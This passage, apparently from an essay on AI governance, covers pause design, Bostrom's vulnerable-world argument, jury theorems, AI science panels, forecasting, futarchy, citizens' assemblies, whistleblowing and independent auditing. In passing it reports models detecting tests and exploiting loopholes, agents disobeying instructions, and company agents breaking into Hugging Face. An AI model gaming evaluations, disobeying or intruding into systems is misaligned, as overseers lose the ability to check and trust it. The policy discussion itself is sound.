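Most of these are reasons to design a pause carefully, but the risk that a pause never ends is harder to deal with. Europe's opposition to genetically modified crops has lasted for decades, although scientific bodies have generally found approved crops as safe as ordinary ones. Someone like Bostrom, who counts the people who die waiting for cures, can fairly worry that voters would treat AI the same way. One solution is for a pause to expire unless governments renew it, but that makes it easier for one impatient government to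 end the pause before the danger has passed.

### The power to stop everyone

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. As an example, Bostrom imagines that physicists had found a way to make a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. If only one person in a million wanted to use it on a city, that would be about 8,000 people today.

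The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, nations can't reliably solve their largest problems together, and people have many different motives, including destructive ones. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half the world's output for over ten years.

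Bostrom considers what it would take to keep people safe if nuclear weapons were easy to make. In one scenario, everyone has to wear a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send recordings to computers, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He knows how sinister this sounds. A government with that power could crush every opponent, and if it ruled the whole world, there would be no rival government to rescue its people. Surveillance meant to prevent one existential risk could create another by locking in the values of whoever ran it.

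Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that superintelligence isn't like a nuclear weapon that anyone could easily make. At the moment, inspectors would need to watch only some factories and large buildings, not people's homes. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites in most of the world's countries for decades without becoming a world government. Rivals could also split enforcement among several countries. If American and Chinese inspectors check each other's data centres, neither country has to trust a single authority, and each can withdraw if the other abuses the arrangement.

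This reply is convincing for the next few years, but it gets weaker as dangerous training runs need fewer chips. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban research into more efficient training partly for this reason, but such a ban would restrict what scientists may publish and discuss. Bostrom's argument also applies to continuing to build more capable AI, which may discover some other weapon that is easy to make. Governments that had refused to inspect a few hundred data centres might then make everyone wear the freedom tags.

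## Which institutions could improve humanity's judgement?

Whether governments choose a short wait, a licence or a ban, someone has to judge how dangerous the next AI system is. A group can do this much better than its members could alone, but only under certain conditions. Condorcet set out the basic conditions in a 1785 book.

Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. If each is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that majority voting in a large group can turn its members' slight tendency to be right, or to be wrong, into near certainty.

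Majority voting loses most of its advantage when voters share the same mistakes. Suppose the evidence is sound on three quarters of questions, where each voter is right 70% of the time, and misleading on the other quarter, where each is right only 30% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority of a large group will nearly always be wrong when the evidence is misleading, and adding voters can't fix that.

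| | One voter is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accuracy, independent mistakes | 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 60% accuracy, shared mistakes | 60% | 71% | 75% |
| 40% accuracy, independent mistakes | 40% | 25% | 2% |

Engineers at rival AI companies tend to share mistakes, so agreement among a hundred of them may be little better evidence than agreement among a few. The theorem also covers only questions of fact, such as whether a model could escape its operators' control, and not how much risk is worth accepting. It assumes that the vote settles the matter, although the people with the best judgement about AI often have no say. An institution therefore needs competence, independence and a link to action, meaning that somebody acts differently because of its conclusions.

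### Panels of scientists

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a regular scientific report on advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international bodies, including China and the European Union, nominated reviewers. The writers kept control of the text and made no policy recommendations.

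The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and Daron Acemoglu and Arvind Narayanan, who doubt much of the case that AI could cause a catastrophe. People who start from different views are less likely to share a mistake. But the advisers don't have to endorse every finding, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, also signed the call.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people unprotected. More testing won't easily resolve this, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests.

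The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader remit, which includes jobs, human rights and children's safety. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. They came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

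The panel published its first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in July. The members write that science can't guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and that evidence of agents disobeying is accumulating. They also think most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI, so they can't examine the fear of a rival's weapons that drives much of the AI race.

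The two panels agree on much, including the evidence dilemma, but they aren't independent of each other. Bengio leads both, two other members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the safety report, and the UN panel cites that report as a source for the dilemma.

Both groups resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed research for governments since 1988 and also avoids recommending policies. The biggest difference is who approves the text. Government delegates approve each summary of the climate panel's work line by line. This is slow and can soften the wording, but it makes the result harder for any government to disown. The AI scientists have the final word on their own reports, which leaves governments freer to ignore the findings.

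The United States, the most important government in AI, has mostly declined to support international assessments of the technology. It has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, according to the United Nations' AI panel. It backed the first international AI safety report but not the second, and it voted against appointing the UN panel, losing by 117 votes to 2. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American delegate calling the panel and a related forum a "significant overreach of the UN’s mandate and competence".

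The AI panels work faster than the climate panel, whose full assessments take five to seven years, but a yearly report is still slow. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, that length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports.

Even excellent science may not change what people do. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60% higher than in 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first report. But the panel has influenced some decisions. In 2018 it found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would mean cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by around 2050. The following May, Britain's official climate advisers recommended a similar target for all greenhouse gases, and Parliament made it law within weeks. The law already gave those advisers a formal role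 in setting the target, so the government had to respond to their advice.

The ozone treaty ties evidence to action even more closely. Its members must review their controls against the scientific evidence at least every four years, and they can tighten limits on the chemicals it covers without negotiating a new treaty. The AI panels have no similar arrangement. The UN panel was due to present its findings to governments in Geneva in July, according to a United Nations (2026) press release, but no government had to respond. Neither panel has yet produced a clear case like the British one.

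### Forecasters

Forecasters have to give a probability that other people can later score, whereas a panel can agree that a danger is serious without saying how likely it is. The usual score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

From 2011 to 2015 the American intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions about world affairs. The winning team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. About an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10%. The top 2% of the team's forecasters became the first "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, so luck can't explain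 most of their success.

The team gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast further from 50%. If several people with different information each think something is 70% likely, the combined forecast can reasonably be higher than 70%. This works only if their information differs, which is Condorcet's condition again.

Most of these questions had answers within a year or so. In the later tournament on existential risk, skill at short-range questions wasn't associated with any particular view about extinction. Forecasters could still help a regulator with nearer questions, such as whether a model will be able to copy itself to outside computers by next summer.

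Forecasts would help only if the regulator took them into account. American intelligence agencies ran a prediction market for their own analysts for about ten years from 2010 and then closed it. Its forecasts never became a regular part of the reports that policymakers read.

### Betting on policies

Hanson, who attacked the idea of a long reflection, has proposed a system called futarchy, in which betting markets would automatically decide which laws pass. Elected representatives would choose a measure of national welfare, and traders would bet on how each proposed law would affect it. A law would pass if market prices clearly indicated that welfare would be higher with it than without it.

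Suppose the proposal is to pause AI training for a year. Traders buy and sell two contracts that each pay between $0 and $100 depending on the country's welfare in 2040. The first counts only if the proposal passes and the second only if it fails. Anyone who traded the contract that doesn't count gets their money back. If the first trades at $62 and the second at $58, the pause becomes law.

These prices may reflect the circumstances in which pauses tend to happen as well as the effects of pausing. If legislators order pauses mainly after frightening accidents, traders will expect worse outcomes with a pause, even if pausing helps. Hanson's system reduces this problem by basing the decision on the prices, so traders learn little from the law's passage that they didn't already know.

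Extinction is harder to bet on. A contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out is worthless, because nobody would be there to collect. A contract that pays $100 if humanity survives pays out in every future where its owner could spend the money, so apart from interest it is worth about $100 however high the risk of extinction is. Futarchy's contracts would have the same flaw, because a trader who only wants to make money cares only about futures with survivors. The table compares two invented policies.

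| Policy | Chance of extinction | Welfare if humanity survives | Expected welfare, counting extinction as zero | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | 60 | 59 | $60 |
| Fast | 40% | 80 | 48 | $80 |

The market would choose the fast policy, even if every trader knew the chance of extinction.

One partial solution is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. A market in such loans would be hard to interpret, because doubts about whether borrowers will repay could easily affect interest rates more than the risk from AI does. If the risk that AI ends the world is 10% over ten years, the fair repayment on $100 is about $111 before ordinary interest, or only an extra 1.1% a year.

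Markets can more easily price smaller disasters, such as an AI system shutting down a power grid. A few cryptocurrency projects have let markets decide on their proposals since 2023, but no national government has tried it.

### Asking the public properly

Panels and markets leave out most of the people who would bear the risk. Ordinary polls include them but collect quick answers. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample of people and give them balanced briefings. The participants discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and then take the survey again.

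The changes can be large. When about 500 American voters met for a long weekend in 2019, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to come legally fell from 79% to 40%.

Texas electricity companies held eight deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998, and the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 1999 the state required companies to add more renewable energy, and Texas later became the country's largest producer of wind power. The polls weren't the only cause, but their results went to people who could use them, because the regulator had asked the companies to consult the public.

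Citizens' assemblies usually meet for longer and write recommendations. In 2017, 64% of an Irish assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the following year 66% of voters supported ending the constitutional ban. Ireland's parliament had promised in advance to respond to the assembly's recommendations. France's president went further in 2019, promising to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but he then dropped or weakened many of them.

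Deliberation about AI has mostly concerned smaller questions than whether to build advanced AI. In October 2023, Stanford University ran a forum for Meta with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants accepted chatbots that behave like humans, as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. Meta chose the subject and didn't ask participants whether anyone should build superintelligence.

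Taiwan gave its participants more influence. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people about online fraud, including adverts that use AI to imitate celebrities. A representative group of 447 then discussed the problem online, and more than 85% supported stricter duties for platforms. The legislature passed a law with similar measures that July, which was easier because hardly anyone defends scam adverts.

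An assembly on superintelligence would be much harder to run fairly. Experts disagree widely about the danger, and people's estimates of it depend heavily on how the question is worded, so whoever wrote the briefing could strongly influence the result. Holding two assemblies with different organisers and briefings would help the public see how much of the answer came from the briefing.

### Can AI help people agree?

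In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small British groups each wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winning statement. Members criticised the statement, the language model wrote new versions, and the group chose between them.

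Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points. The revised statements also reflected dissenters' criticisms, not only the majority's opinion.

However, a group can agree on a shared mistake, and the machine didn't check facts. The statements also weren't binding, so the experiment is evidence about opinions, not decisions.

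Later work suggests that people should be careful about who runs such a system. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, including one of the Habermas Machine's creators, had chatbots discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Extra training made the chatbots up to 51% more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make their claims less accurate. Google DeepMind would have a conflict of interest in mediating a debate about whether it should stop building advanced AI.

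### Candour inside the companies

Many of the people who know most about the dangers of AI work for companies that could lose money by acting on them. Employees in other industries face the same problem. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the stock-market regulator (7%). Of the employees the researchers could name, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. More people speak up when the law makes it worth the risk. In health care, where it often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere.

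Public disclosure has changed at least one decision at OpenAI. In May 2024, journalists revealed that people leaving the company could lose their shares if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Within days, OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from the agreements.

A dispute in October 2026 over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers was harder to settle. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs at about the same time. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator that investigated how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports Korbak's claim that the company blamed the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was fired for warning that OpenAI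 was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni denies leaking company secrets. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material outside the company.

OpenAI said its investigation found that all three researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. It also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

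There is some evidence for each side. All three researchers had publicly criticised OpenAI or warned about AI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier post in which Korbak was glad to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what the company did. That suggests OpenAI tolerated criticism, at least for a time. But it hasn't said what the further breach was, and it removed three people who were central to its work with outsiders.

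A company needs to protect secrets, and someone can break its rules while doing valuable safety work. In April 2024 OpenAI also dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling superintelligence and later co-wrote the 2024 paper on growth and existential risk. Outsiders can't tell whether any of these dismissals was fair, and the remaining staff may keep quiet as a precaution. A regulator or tribunal that could examine the evidence in confidence would help both honest employees and a company that had acted properly.

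Since January 2026, California has protected certain employees of frontier AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, or to managers who can deal with it. The law doesn't clearly protect someone who talks to a private organisation like METR.

### Who should pay the inspector?

Outside evaluators can publish things that employees can't, but they may not be independent of the companies they evaluate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that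 a plant was within the limits, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

This is unusually strong evidence that an institution changed behaviour, and the reform would be easy to copy. AI companies still mostly choose their own evaluators and decide what those evaluators can see or publish. A levy on all frontier developers could pay for inspections, and a regulator could assign the inspectors. Far fewer people can evaluate an advanced AI model than can measure smoke, so a shortage of competent inspectors might at first matter more than a lack of independence.

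Tests have already affected some AI releases. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies acted on those results voluntarily, though.

### Why companies supply too little safety

Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* treats safety as something a society's institutions can supply well or badly. Markets supply it well when the harm is quick and obvious to buyers. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet, never recovered after a series of crashes, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is slow, hard to see or spread over many people, as with asbestos and leaded petrol.

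Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. This made kitchens safer, but people took decades to understand the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer.

Nielsen expects AI companies to support safety work when it helps them grow and suppress it when it doesn't, whatever their staff intend. Customers want a chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult them, but they have much less reason to pay for one that won't speed up the discovery of dangerous weapons. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026 are some evidence against this view, since both companies accepted a setback. But the delays were short, and Nielsen's claim is about which companies will dominate in the long run.

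The standard economic remedy is a tax equal to the expected harm. At $10 million a life, eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. The tax should therefore be $80 million on a release with a one in a billion chance of causing those deaths, and $80 billion on one with a one in a million chance. Nobody can measure such small probabilities, so almost any tax would be defensible. People can measure carbon dioxide emissions, but Nielsen notes that three American administrations still put the damage from a tonne at roughly $50, under $10 and over $200. He suggests starting with narrower taxes, such as one on security flaws.

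People built special institutions to deal with problems like acid rain and the spread of nuclear weapons, which markets didn't solve by themselves. Nielsen observes that the worse people expected a threat to be, the better they responded. People don't agree about the threat from superintelligence, and some companies profit from doubt about it. A trusted panel or an honest evaluator would therefore improve safety even without the power to stop anyone, because it could help people agree that there is a problem.

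### Judging well at speed

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) looks for standards that people with very different politics could accept if superintelligence were on its way. Some of these standards concern outcomes. For example, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would share the risk of extinction, so she should also share the benefits if things go well. Another standard is that policies should prevent the mistreatment of any AI systems that turn out to be conscious.

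The paper's other standards concern how people decide. Decision-makers need technical understanding and wisdom, which the paper defines as reliably getting the most important things at least approximately right. They must also be able to act quickly and change rules that no longer make sense. For example, rules about consent might need to change. If an AI system could talk almost anyone into almost anything, a person's agreement might mean little unless they had their own AI adviser.

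These standards can conflict. A government that can act within days may not have time to consult the public or find out that it is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues allow for this by accepting the ability to slow AI development, so that slower institutions can keep up, as an alternative to fast decisions. A citizens' assembly that needs six months is no use if the models it is discussing will be obsolete in three. Halving the speed of AI development would help as much as halving the time the assembly needs.
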